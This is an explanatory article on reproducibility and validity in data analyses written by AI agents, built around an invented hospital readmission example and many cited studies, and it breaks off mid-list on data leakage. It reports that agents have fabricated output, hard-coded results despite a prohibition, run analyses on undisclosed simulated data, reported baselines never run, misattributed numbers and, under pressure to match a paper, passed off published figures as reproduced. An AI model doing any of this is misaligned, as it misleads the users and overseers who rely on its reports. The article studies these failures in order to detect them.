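# Reproducibility and Validity in Data Analyses Written by AI Agents

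## What do "reproducible" and "valid" mean for an analysis that an AI agent wrote?

An analysis is reproducible if running the same code on the same data gives the same results. It is valid if the results support the analyst's claim, which requires measuring the right thing, making a fair comparison and drawing a correct inference. Statisticians distinguished the two properties well before AI systems wrote analyses. In *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, Leek and Peng (2015) pointed out that a reproducible analysis can still suffer from missing data, poor study design or confounding, in which an outside factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

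AI agents have made the distinction between reproducibility and validity more pressing. An agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code over many steps with little or no human input. When an agent analyses data, it produces a pipeline, the full chain of code that turns raw data into reported results. Anyone who has the data can rerun the code and compare the output, often within minutes. Checking whether the output answers the question takes longer, because the checker must know where the data came from and what the question meant.

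### A running example

Suppose a hospital keeps a table of 8,000 discharges from one year. Each row gives the patient's number, age, ward, diagnosis and discharge date, whether a nurse called the patient in the following week, and the date of the next admission, if any. A manager gives the table to an agent and asks whether the calls reduce readmissions within 30 days.

The agent inspects the file, removes duplicate rows and creates a column for readmission. It then fits a regression model, which estimates how readmission differs between patients of the same age and diagnosis who did and did not get a call. It writes a two-page report that gives the reduction as 4.6 percentage points, and attaches the script. The manager runs the script and also gets 4.6.

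On the way the agent settled a number of matters that the manager never saw:

- whether an empty cell in the call column means "no call" or "not known"
- what to do with patients who died within 30 days and so could not return
- whether a planned return, for chemotherapy say, counts as a readmission
- which record to keep when two share a patient and a date
- whether five stays by one patient count as five independent observations
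- which patient characteristics to adjust for
- how to fill in missing ages (this agent draws them at random from similar patients)

Each of these is an analytical choice, a decision with more than one option. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) calls a choice with at least two defensible options a "fork".

The example is invented, but its division of labour is realistic. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. The agents decided how to clean the data, transform variables, handle missing values and fit the model, and which adjustments to make. They submitted reproducible code and a written report. One task used American election surveys to test whether the link between ideology and policy positions is stronger among people who watch more television news. The estimates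 ranged from negative to positive, even among the runs that a separate AI auditor judged methodologically sound.

Routine choices about preparing data can matter as much as statistical ones. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models, in 480 attempts, to merge twelve years of Canadian appointment records, identify reappointments and regress the reappointment rate on the number of appointments. Some models left out files. Others differed in how they broke ties between records or handled rows with no department name. The regression slope varied in both sign and size, although most attempts would still have led a reader to conclude that there was no statistically significant relationship. The models wrote their code without seeing its output, so an agent that checks intermediate results might vary less.

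Reading the script doesn't always reveal why the agent made a choice. A reader of the hospital script can see that the agent turned empty cells into "no call" but not whether it had any reason to. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) argues that code alone is often not enough to understand, and so to judge, an analyst's reasoning. A checklist of known choices can also miss some of the agent's decisions. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses were not on the fixed list they had prepared, and in one example a decision missing from the list shifted the conclusion.

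### Reproducibility, robustness and replicability

The most careful recent definitions come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a US-funded programme in which 865 researchers assessed published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines three kinds of test, all of which keep the original question. A test of reproducibility repeats the same analysis on the same data. A test of robustness applies justifiable alternative analyses to the same data. A test of replicability uses independent data.

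In the hospital example, the manager tests reproducibility by rerunning the analysis. A colleague who excludes planned returns and adjusts for ward is testing robustness. Testing replicability requires another set of discharges, from next year or a different hospital.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the same main distinction. It defines reproducibility, or "computational reproducibility", as consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. SCORE's term "robustness" covers the case in between, which uses the same data but a different analysis. The distinction matters in practice because SCORE's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related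 to one another, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

Fields have used these words in opposite ways, so older texts need careful reading. In the early 1990s, researchers who processed seismic recordings began to use "reproducible research" for work published with the data and code behind its figures. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, instead used "replicability" for work with the original author's materials and "reproducibility" for results rebuilt without them. It swapped the two definitions in 2020. The Center for Open Science acknowledges that it has also been inconsistent, since its "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys the conflicting definitions and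 proposes another, under which independent investigators must reach the same conclusions by following the original team's documentation.

### Validity

None of these terms means "correct", and the Center for Open Science cautions that even "credible" does not mean "true". Correctness is a matter of validity, which applies more to claims than to numbers. *Beyond Reproducible Research* separates statements about the data at hand from inferences about an unobserved population. "In this table, patients whom a nurse phoned came back to this hospital less often" is a statement about the data, and a careful rerun can largely confirm it. "The calls prevent readmissions" is an inference, and the same 4.6 may not support it.

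Researchers who study interventions usually distinguish four kinds of validity, following the methodologists Cook and Campbell. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* organises its requirements around them, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reduces each to a plain question. Applied to the hospital they look like this:

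| Kind of validity | Question | A failure in the hospital analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Did the analyst measure what the claim is about? | The table records returns to this hospital only, so a patient readmitted elsewhere counts as a success. |
| Internal | Did the calls cause the difference? | Nurses mostly reached patients who were already in better health. |
| Statistical conclusion | Is there an effect, how large is it and how certain is it? | The agent treated repeated stays by one patient as independent, so the margin of error is too narrow. |
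| External | Where else does the finding hold? | The agent recommends calls for every hospital in the region on evidence from one. |

Choosing a column to represent a concept, here "next admission" for "readmission", is called operationalisation, and construct validity depends on it. Statistical conclusion validity depends on the choice of method as well as the arithmetic. García-Pérez (2012), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, requires methods that are accurate in small samples and logically capable of answering the research question. He lists repeated testing with optional stopping and no control of the false-positive rate as a common threat.

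An analysis can have one type of validity and lack another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes the four types as parallel, so a study can convincingly establish cause and effect even though the treatment it tested fails to represent the concept in the theory. If the hospital had chosen whom to call by lottery, the internal validity problem in the table would largely disappear, but the data would still be missing readmissions to other hospitals.

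Studies of AI analysts sometimes use "validity" in a much weaker sense. Cui and Alexander call an output valid if it has the expected columns, names, data types and range of values. Nearly all the outputs passed this test, including ones whose regression slopes had opposite signs.

### Four acts that people call reproducing

"Reproducing" an agent's analysis can mean doing any of four things, which differ a good deal in what they can reveal.

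The least demanding check is to rerun the script on the machine where the agent wrote it. Gundersen calls this repeatability and is dismissive of it because executing the same program on the same hardware means only that someone else pushes a button. The results can still differ between runs. Some algorithms make random draws, which change each time unless the script sets a random seed (the number that fixes those draws). Graphics processors can also add small variations.

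Rerunning in a clean environment is harder, because the script may rely on software that the agent installed but never listed. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three coding agents write programs for 50 tasks in each of four programming languages. They ran every program in a fresh container, an isolated system with little beyond the language and its package installer. In Python, 86% of Claude Code's programs, 88% of Codex's and 32% of Gemini Code Assist's ran at the first attempt. All of the Python programs ran after the agents were shown the error messages and revised their work, in at most ten rounds. In an earlier study with different tasks, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) found that 89.2% of 120 Python projects ran as delivered. Most of these tasks were general programming and few were statistical,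 and success meant only that the code ran without error, not that it returned the same numbers. Still, at least in Python, agents seem able to fix most of these failures once somebody runs the code and shows them the error.

Another kind of check is to write new code from the method description and run it on the original data. Gundersen classifies reproductions by what the original team shares (text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three), and this is his text-with-data type. It can expose an error in the original script, since a second programmer is unlikely to make the same one, but a mismatch is hard to interpret. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classifies 420 claims from 20 papers that agents failed to reproduce. Data problems, mostly unavailable data, accounted for 59.8% of them. For another 11.2%, the paper and its documentation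 left more than one analysis possible. The agents also made mistakes, including 25 departures from the reported method or comparison and 13 wrong cohorts (the group of people under study). Few of these failures are therefore evidence that the original finding was wrong.

The loosest of the four is to regenerate the analysis by giving a new agent the data and the question and letting it make every choice again. This isn't reproduction under Gundersen's definition, because the new agent doesn't follow anyone's documentation. In SCORE's terms it is closer to a test of robustness. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents independently test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one exchange-traded fund. For trading volume, the median estimate was growth of 5.84% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points. The choice of whether to count volume in dollars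 or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that had made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Because the fund's price rose over the decade, growth in dollar volume and growth in share volume are different questions, and the agents had picked between them without being asked to. For market efficiency, the choice between signed and absolute values of a correlation separated a median of +1.6% a year from one of −0.6%. These differences would remain even if every script reran perfectly.

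### What a rerun compares

A little notation shows why. Write A for the code, D for the data and s for the random seed. The result is

r = A(D, s).

*Openness and Reproducibility* (2018), a formal treatment of the subject, counts a method of analysis as reliable if applying it to D consistently yields the same result. A method can meet that condition and return the same wrong number every time. To talk about wrongness the notation needs a target. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should state its target quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model, then link it to something that data can inform. For the hospital, four quantities lie on the way from the truth to the printed result:

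- θ, the true effect of a call on readmission to any hospital within 30 days
- θₘ, the effect of a call on the recorded outcome, readmission to this hospital
- β, the difference that the agent's model would show with unlimited data of the same kind
- r*, the number that the agent's stated method gives on the actual 8,000 discharges, free of coding mistakes and of luck in the random draws

The distance from the result to the truth is then

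r − θ = (θₘ − θ) + (β − θₘ) + (r* − β) + (r − r*).

The brackets are, in order, the measurement gap, the design bias, the sampling error and the computing error. The intermediate quantities cancel in pairs, so the equation holds whatever their values. Survey researchers have long divided error in a similar way. *TED-On* (2019) builds on a framework that defines error as the obtained value minus the true one, with separate components for measurement, processing, coverage and sampling. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) splits prediction error in a comparable way.

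Now let someone rerun the code, perhaps with another seed s′ on another machine, and get r′. The target, the measure, the design and the data are all as before, so θ, θₘ, β and r* have not changed. Subtracting one result from the other leaves

r − r′ = (r − r*) − (r′ − r*).

The measurement gap, the design bias and the sampling error have dropped out. Part of the computing error drops out too: if a faulty line in the script deletes some patients by accident, it deletes them in both runs. Only effects of the machine, the software versions and the seed can make r and r′ differ. Everything else is a preserved error, one written into the code or the data that every rerun therefore repeats. (Data leakage, where a predictive model learns from information it would not have in real use, is of this sort.)

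Some invented numbers, in percentage points, with a minus sign for fewer readmissions:

| Step | Value reached | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| True effect on readmission to any hospital (θ) | −1.00 | |
| Nurses send some worried patients to other hospitals, which the table misses (θₘ) | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Nurses mostly reached healthier patients (β) | −5.00 | −3.00 |
| This year's patients differ a little from the long-run average (r*) | −4.60 | +0.40 |
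| Random filling-in of missing ages (r) | −4.61 | −0.01 |

The errors add up to −3.61, and the result overstates the benefit of a call more than fourfold. The manager reruns the script in a clean environment with a new seed and gets −4.58, which is within 0.03 of a point of the first run.

Nobody could make such a table for a real analysis, because θ, θₘ and β are unknown. The National Academies illustrate the same difficulty with an archery target. Arrows that land close together in an outer ring are precise but not accurate, and an observer who cannot see the bull's-eye cannot tell that they missed it.

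Changing something that the rerun holds fixed can shift the larger errors. Next year's discharges would bring a new sampling error, but the same nurses would presumably still reach the healthier patients. Assigning the calls by lottery would remove most of the design bias. A second agent starting from the same question and table might adjust for more diagnoses and reduce that bias somewhat. It could do little about the measurement gap, because readmissions to other hospitals are not in the table.

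## Which errors does rerunning catch, and what is a successful rerun worth?

When the hospital manager reran the script, the manager compared one output with another. But an agent writes its report as text, so it can type in a figure that no code produced or copy a real figure into the wrong sentence. A thorough rerun therefore compares the new output with the old output, and the output with the report. A checker who makes only the first comparison, or only checks that the script finishes without an error message, will miss errors that rerunning could have caught.

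### Reported numbers that do not match the output

Suppose the report also states that calls work best for patients over 75, whose readmissions fall by 7.1 points. If the script never separates patients by age, no rerun will produce 7.1. A manager who looks for that number in the output will find it missing, but one who checks only the headline figure of 4.6 won't notice.

Mismatches of this kind have been common in some agents' work and rare in others'. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three coding agents produced 117 computer science papers, choosing the ideas, running the experiments and writing up the results. Two of the researchers then compared each paper's text with its code, logs and result files. The text did not match these records in 5% of the papers from Codex, 31% of those from Claude Code and 77% of those from Kimi Code. Some papers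 reported results for a baseline (a method that the new one is compared with) that the agent had never run. The mismatches were hard to detect from the papers alone. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

Rerunning would expose only some of these mismatches. If a reported accuracy differs from the result file, comparing the two is enough. But Zhang and colleagues also counted papers that described components missing from the code, or settings the agent had not used. Rerunning such code can return exactly the reported numbers, and the discrepancy appears only when someone compares the code with the text. Omissions are even harder to detect. In 18% to 33% of papers, depending on the agent, the experiments departed from the plan or the write-up,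 for instance by leaving out a planned comparison. A rerun can't reveal that an experiment is missing unless the report says it was run.

Agents may invent numbers less often than they misattribute real ones. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that nine agents had written on open problems in the computational and physical sciences. The researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand; 211 were reported results and the rest were mostly settings. The agents' files did not support 53 of the 211 results as reported, but 47 of those 53 values did appear in the files, attached to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported results were misattributed in this way. In one paper, the agent credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline.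 In another, a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

The remaining six numbers were not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them.

The obvious automatic check is to search the output files for each reported number. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of values whose last digits the researchers had altered, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that chance matches are common. Rerunning the code first doesn't help, since it regenerates the same files with the same stray values. To verify a number, the checker has to establish which output the sentence refers to.

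They wrote a program that attempts this by comparing the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching number in the files. It certifies the match only if the true value scores better than a set of slightly altered values. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable to the right source. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, and most of those it did not certify were fine, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number rather than evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7.

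Agents again differed widely. On average, the program certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 63% in those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% in those by each of the other seven agents. It managed to check only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

### Code that works only where the agent wrote it

A rerun in a clean environment is best at catching missing files and unlisted packages. The script runs on the agent's own machine because the files and packages it needs are already there, but it stops on a machine that lacks them.

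Whether a fault stops a rerun for good depends on who does the rerunning. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published papers, with 221 results to reproduce. Many of the archives lacked packages, pointed to folders on the original author's computer or relied on outdated software. Claude Code repaired every such fault and got 93.4% of the results right. Codex returned no answer for 17.8% and got 62.1% right. Nobody could reproduce ten of the results with the available materials, but the rest had come out identically in three manual runs, so the failures were mostly due to the agents, not the papers.

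An agent that repairs a script to make it run is no longer running the same code. Replacing a folder name is harmless. But suppose the hospital script reads a cleaned table that the first agent edited by hand and then deleted. A second agent might build a new "cleaned" table from the raw one, making its own guesses about duplicates and empty cells. The rerun would then succeed, and the manager wouldn't learn that a file was missing unless the second agent listed its changes.

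Leftover notebook state is a less visible fault. A notebook is a document of code blocks that the user can run in any order, while the results stay in memory. The hospital agent might run a block that removes planned returns, decide against removing them and delete the block. The table in memory still lacks those patients, and the agent calculates 4.6 from it. Restarting the notebook and running it from the top includes the planned returns and gives a different result, but rerunning only the last block in the same session gives 4.6 again.

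Running a script twice reveals unseeded randomness if the effect is larger than the rounding. In the hospital example, filling in ages at random moved the estimate by a few hundredths of a point. The effect can be much larger when an agent randomly splits the data into one part for fitting a predictive model and a small part for testing it. Setting a seed makes the reruns agree by repeating the same random draw, so a result that depended on a lucky split will recur every time. Running the script with several different seeds is therefore more informative than running it several times with one.

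### Errors that travel with the script

Rerunning a script does not catch a false number written into it. The clearest examples come from *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the numerical results. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for delivering what the instructions asked for and 21% for data accuracy. No agent scored above 90% on all four of the benchmark's criteria in any task.

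In several tasks the agents fabricated output. When a plausible simulation they had written hit an error or ran too slowly, they filled the output files using simplified formulas, fixed values or hand-fitted curves instead of finding the cause. In a task on quantum materials, the agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but its plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew the figures from a decay formula with constants typed into the code. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had explicitly forbidden typed-in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents lost track of this rule over a long session. They don't report how often agents fabricated output.

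Anyone who reran those plotting scripts would get the same figures. The researchers could recognise the fabrication because experts had already reproduced each paper and supplied the correct numbers. The user of an ordinary analysis doesn't have those numbers to check against.

Data simulated inside the script are harder to spot because the rest of the analysis is genuine. Suppose the hospital agent can't open the discharge file. It writes a few lines that generate 8,000 plausible patients so it can test the rest of the code, then reports the result as if it came from the hospital. The script now uses undisclosed synthetic data, but with a fixed seed it reruns without error and gives 4.6 on any computer, even one that has never held the hospital's file. On portability alone, it would rate higher than a script that analyzes the real data but fails because a package is missing.

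Agents also make ordinary coding mistakes that cause silent errors, where the output is plausible but wrong and there is no sign of failure. In one physics task, the agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in the code, which excluded the main processes it was supposed to simulate. In another, it left out a step that reorders the data, so the simulated light pulse moved outside the time window of the results. A spot check may miss an error that shows up in only some of the results. In a nuclear physics task, the agent solved a simplified equation instead of the full set. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, where the benchmark allowed 0.5 MeV.

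### Error types and kinds of reproduction

The table below shows which of the main error types each of the four ways of reproducing an analysis catches. "Caught" means the check normally fails or shows a visible mismatch, "sometimes" means the result depends on the case, and "preserved" means the check passes and the error remains. The marks are based on how each check works, not on an experiment, and they assume a careful checker who traces every reported number to its own output.

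| Error | Rerun, same machine | Rerun, clean environment | New code from the method description | Regenerated analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that no code produced, including results of experiments never run | caught | caught | caught | sometimes |
| Real number from the wrong experiment | caught | caught | caught | sometimes |
| Text describes settings that the code did not use | preserved | preserved | sometimes | preserved |
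| Missing file or unlisted package | preserved | caught | sometimes | sometimes |
| Leftover notebook state | sometimes | caught | sometimes | sometimes |
| Unseeded randomness | caught | caught | sometimes | sometimes |
| Result typed into the script | preserved | preserved | caught | sometimes |
| Data simulated inside the script | preserved | preserved | caught | sometimes |
| Silent coding mistake | preserved | preserved | caught | sometimes |
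| Wrong labels in the data file | preserved | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Data leakage | preserved | preserved | sometimes | sometimes |
| Wrong measure, unfair baseline or selected result | preserved | preserved | preserved | sometimes |

For new code, "caught" means only that the two results differ, and somebody still has to explain why. Regenerated analyses are mostly marked "sometimes" because agents that start again from the question often get different results whether or not there was an error.

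### When the checker already knows the answer

A checker can also report a match that it never obtained. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on the ten results in their collection that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. The correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. The agents received only the code and data in one condition, and also the published paper in a second. In a third, they received the paper and an instruction to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones.

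| What the agent received | Claude Code: correct refusals | Codex: correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 63.3% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and the instruction to seek agreement | 70% | 60% |

When the agents went wrong, they tended to take numbers from the paper and present them as results they had reproduced.

The reported effect of the instruction is a fall from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex, but the table shows that these comparisons have different starting points. Seeing the paper caused the whole fall for Claude Code, whereas the instruction mattered more than the paper for Codex. Each percentage comes from 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs each), so the gap between 63.3% and 70% is two attempts. The sample is too small to show which agent is more suggestible, but it is enough to show that the problem exists.

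Overall accuracy would have hidden this. Under the same instruction, Codex's accuracy across all 221 results was 74.1%, up from 62.1% with code and data alone, largely because it left fewer tasks unanswered (0.5%, down from 17.8%). Pressure to find the expected number seems to make an agent more persistent but less honest about failure. The hospital manager could avoid most of this by giving a checking agent the script and the table, but not the report, and then comparing the agent's numbers with those in the report.

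### What a pass is worth

How much a successful rerun should raise confidence in an analysis depends on how common each type of error is and how often a rerun misses each type. The following invented numbers show how the calculation works.

In a hypothetical set of 100 analyses by agents, 30 contain a preserved error, 10 contain an error that a rerun can catch, and 60 are sound. Of the sound analyses, 98% pass a rerun, and the other 2% fail for harmless reasons such as a server being down. The pass rate is also 98% for analyses with preserved errors, because those errors don't cause a rerun to fail. Of the analyses with catchable errors, 10% pass.

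| | Analyses | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 58.8 | 1.2 |
| Preserved error | 30 | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| Catchable error | 10 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 100 | 89.2 | 10.8 |

Before the rerun, 40% of the analyses were flawed. Among those that pass, 34% (30.4 out of 89.2) are still flawed, even though the rerun has removed nearly all the errors it could.

A failed rerun is much more informative than a successful one. Of the 10.8 analyses that fail, 9.6 (89%) are flawed, so it makes sense to reject or investigate an analysis that doesn't rerun. A successful rerun alone is little reason to accept one.

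More generally, let p be the share of analyses with preserved errors and c the share with catchable ones, and assume for simplicity that no analysis has both. If a rerun passes a fraction a of the sound analyses and of those with preserved errors, and a fraction b of those with catchable errors, then the flawed share among the passes is

(ap + bc) / (a(1 − c) + bc).

A perfect checker would have b = 0, which simplifies the expression to p / (1 − c), or 30/90 = 33% in the example. Improving the rerun from good to perfect therefore gains about one percentage point. Gaining much more would require reducing p, which rerunning doesn't do.

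The same formula suggests that a pass will become weaker evidence of a sound analysis as agents get better at writing portable code. Suppose they fix most catchable errors before delivering the work, so that only two analyses in 100 have one, while 30 still have preserved errors. More of the analyses are sound than before, but a pass lowers the flawed share only from 32% to 31%, because rerunning can screen out only those two.

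### Does the check come too late?

Leek and Peng compare poor data analysis to a disease that reproducibility helps diagnose faster but doesn't prevent. Referees and editors can inspect reproducible work and reject it if it is flawed, but referees often lack the time or training to find the flaws. Leek and Peng would put more effort into prevention, by teaching data analysis to many more people and testing by experiment which methods and software keep people with only basic training from making mistakes.

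Peng had already argued this more bluntly in *Treading a New Path for Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2013), writing that we can infer "practically nothing" about the validity of a conclusion from the reproducibility of the analysis. He also objected that outsiders can usually check an analysis only after publication, when mistakes are hardest to correct. In *Is Reproducibility as Effective as Disclosure?*, Peng (2015) added that requiring people to share data and code may deter the few who commit fraud but will not stop the many more who analyse data badly.

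The best argument for reproducibility is that outsiders can't find errors in an analysis they can't reconstruct. In *The reproducibility crisis in science*, Peng (2015) concedes that gibberish can be perfectly reproducible, but credits reproducibility with exposing the errors in two of the best-known failures of data analysis, one in economics and one in cancer research.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that average growth in advanced economies dropped to −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited their work to support austerity. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the data on the economists' website because the site did not specify the exact series, years and methods. Reinhart and Rogoff then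 sent them the working spreadsheet, and with it they came close to the published figures and saw how those had been calculated.

A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out five countries. The economists had also excluded some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They gave each country equal weight regardless of how many years it had spent above the 90% line, so New Zealand's one remaining year, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as Britain's nineteen. With all the data included and each year weighted equally, average growth above the line was 2.2%.

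Reopening the spreadsheet would have given −0.1% every time. The reproduction added a working copy in which Herndon and colleagues could switch on each problem separately. The formula error, the exclusion of years and the weighting each lower the average from 2.2% to 1.9% on their own. Together they lower it to 0.0%, and a copying error for New Zealand accounts for the last tenth of a point. Nobody could have worked out this breakdown from the published paper. The weighting is more a debatable choice than a slip. Herndon and colleagues concede that nineteen consecutive years in one country may not deserve nineteen times the weight of a single year elsewhere.

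The cancer case is more alarming. In 2006 a group at Duke University claimed that patterns of gene activity in laboratory cell lines could predict which patients would respond to which chemotherapy. In *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) reconstructed the original study and several follow-ups from public data and scattered files. By then, clinical trials were already using the predictions to assign patients to treatments.

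For the drug cisplatin, they ran the original group's software and exactly reproduced the published heatmap, a coloured grid of gene activity. But the published list of genes was wrong, which a comparison of the heatmaps alone would have missed. Of the 45 names on the list, 41 were off by one row, so each belonged to the gene next to the one the software had selected. The other four included the DNA-repair genes that the original paper had highlighted as biologically convincing. The software did not select any of these four, and the equipment used for that dataset did not measure two of them.

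Other errors were in the data. In the file for the drug doxorubicin, somebody had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" for the cell lines, which could lead doctors to give a drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. Rerunning the code would not catch these errors, because it would read the same file and return the same result.

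The original group had shared data but not code, and Peng estimates that reconstructing the analysis took roughly 2,000 hours. The journal retracted the 2006 paper in 2011.

Both cases support the reply to Leek and Peng, within limits. Public data alone were not enough for the economists' critics, and in the Duke case they were enough only for two very patient specialists. In both cases, the critics also kept investigating once the numbers matched. Agents weaken the objection about timing, because the hospital manager can get the script and rerun it before acting on the report, without waiting for publication. They probably strengthen the objection about referees, because they can produce analyses far faster than people with the relevant knowledge can read them.

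The reply also assumes that outsiders receive the material they need. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, reviewed what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. Twenty of the systems (83%) came with code, but only nine (38%) came with random seeds or execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did. The reviewers did not test whether any of the code still runs. Traces matter because a final script contains only the analysis the agent kept. The script the hospital has might show 8,000 simulated patients with no explanation, while the trace would show the agent failing to open the discharge file and generating the patients instead.

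## How does data leakage survive every rerun?

Data leakage inflates a predictive model's measured accuracy by giving it information that it would not have in real use, and every rerun repeats the error.

Suppose the hospital manager now asks the agent to build a model that predicts, on the day patients leave, which of them will return within 30 days, and to report how accurate it is. The agent can't measure accuracy on the patients it used to fit the model, because a flexible model can memorise who came back. The usual solution is to fit the model on a training set, say 6,400 of the 8,000 discharges, then predict the outcomes of the other 1,600, the test set, and count the errors. With little data, analysts often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into several parts, fit the model on all but one, test it on the part they left out, and repeat until each part has been left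 out once. In both methods the test cases stand in for future patients, which works only if they played no role in building the model.

### Kinds of leakage

The standard taxonomy comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how somebody collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their eight types fall into three groups, shown here with invented hospital examples:

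| Group | Type | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | The agent measures accuracy on the same discharges it fitted the model to. |
| | Joint preprocessing | It fills in missing ages using the whole table, then splits the table. |
| | Joint feature selection | It picks the diagnoses that best predict readmission in the whole table, then splits the table. |
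| | Duplicates | The same discharge appears in both sets. |
| Features that are not legitimate | (no subtypes) | The model uses the nurse's call, which comes after discharge. |
| Test set unlike the population of interest | Temporal leakage | The agent trains on December's patients and tests on March's. |
| | Dependent cases | One patient's five stays end up on both sides of the split. |
| | Sampling bias | The agent drops patients with unclear diagnoses, who are the hardest to predict. |

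The nurse's call is a bad predictor because nobody knows on the day of discharge whether a nurse will reach the patient. Also, a patient who is back in hospital after two days can't answer the phone at home, so "no call" partly records the readmission that the model is supposed to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. They don't divide this kind of leakage further because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field.

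The third group fits only a broad definition of leakage. When an analyst drops the difficult cases, the test becomes too easy, but no information passes from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. They include it because, like other leakage, it comes from spurious correlations and inflates accuracy.

They also call a finding reproducible only if the researchers analysed the data correctly. On their Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they reject computational reproducibility as too narrow a standard, because a result can meet it even when the code has outright bugs.

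### How many papers have leaks

The best-known count comes from the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which collected reviews of errors in 17 fields and found 329 affected papers. The journal version a year later gave 294 papers, also in 17 fields. Stricter counting probably explains much of the drop. The preprint counted all 62 papers from one radiology review, while the later list counts 16. The latest total on the Princeton University page, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields. Almost half of the increase since the journal version comes from one review of legal prediction, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

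These totals don't give an error rate, since they depend on which fields someone has reviewed. The individual reviews are more informative, but the share of papers with leaks varies widely, from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they would have missed leaks that the text doesn't mention. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total is a vast underestimate.

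Their own case study shows that reading the code can reveal leakage that a paper's text does not. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on the subject and found leakage in all four that compared the two approaches. One team had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with values filled in that way, and one had used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. None of these errors could be detected from the text of the papers. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

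### High accuracy from pure noise

A leak can produce almost perfect accuracy from data that contain no information. A standard textbook example has 50 patients, half of them with a disease, and 5,000 measurements per patient. Every measurement is a random number, so no model can beat a coin toss on new patients, and the true error rate is 50%. The analyst takes three steps:

1. Calculate how strongly each measurement correlates with the disease across all 50 patients, and keep the 100 with the highest correlation.
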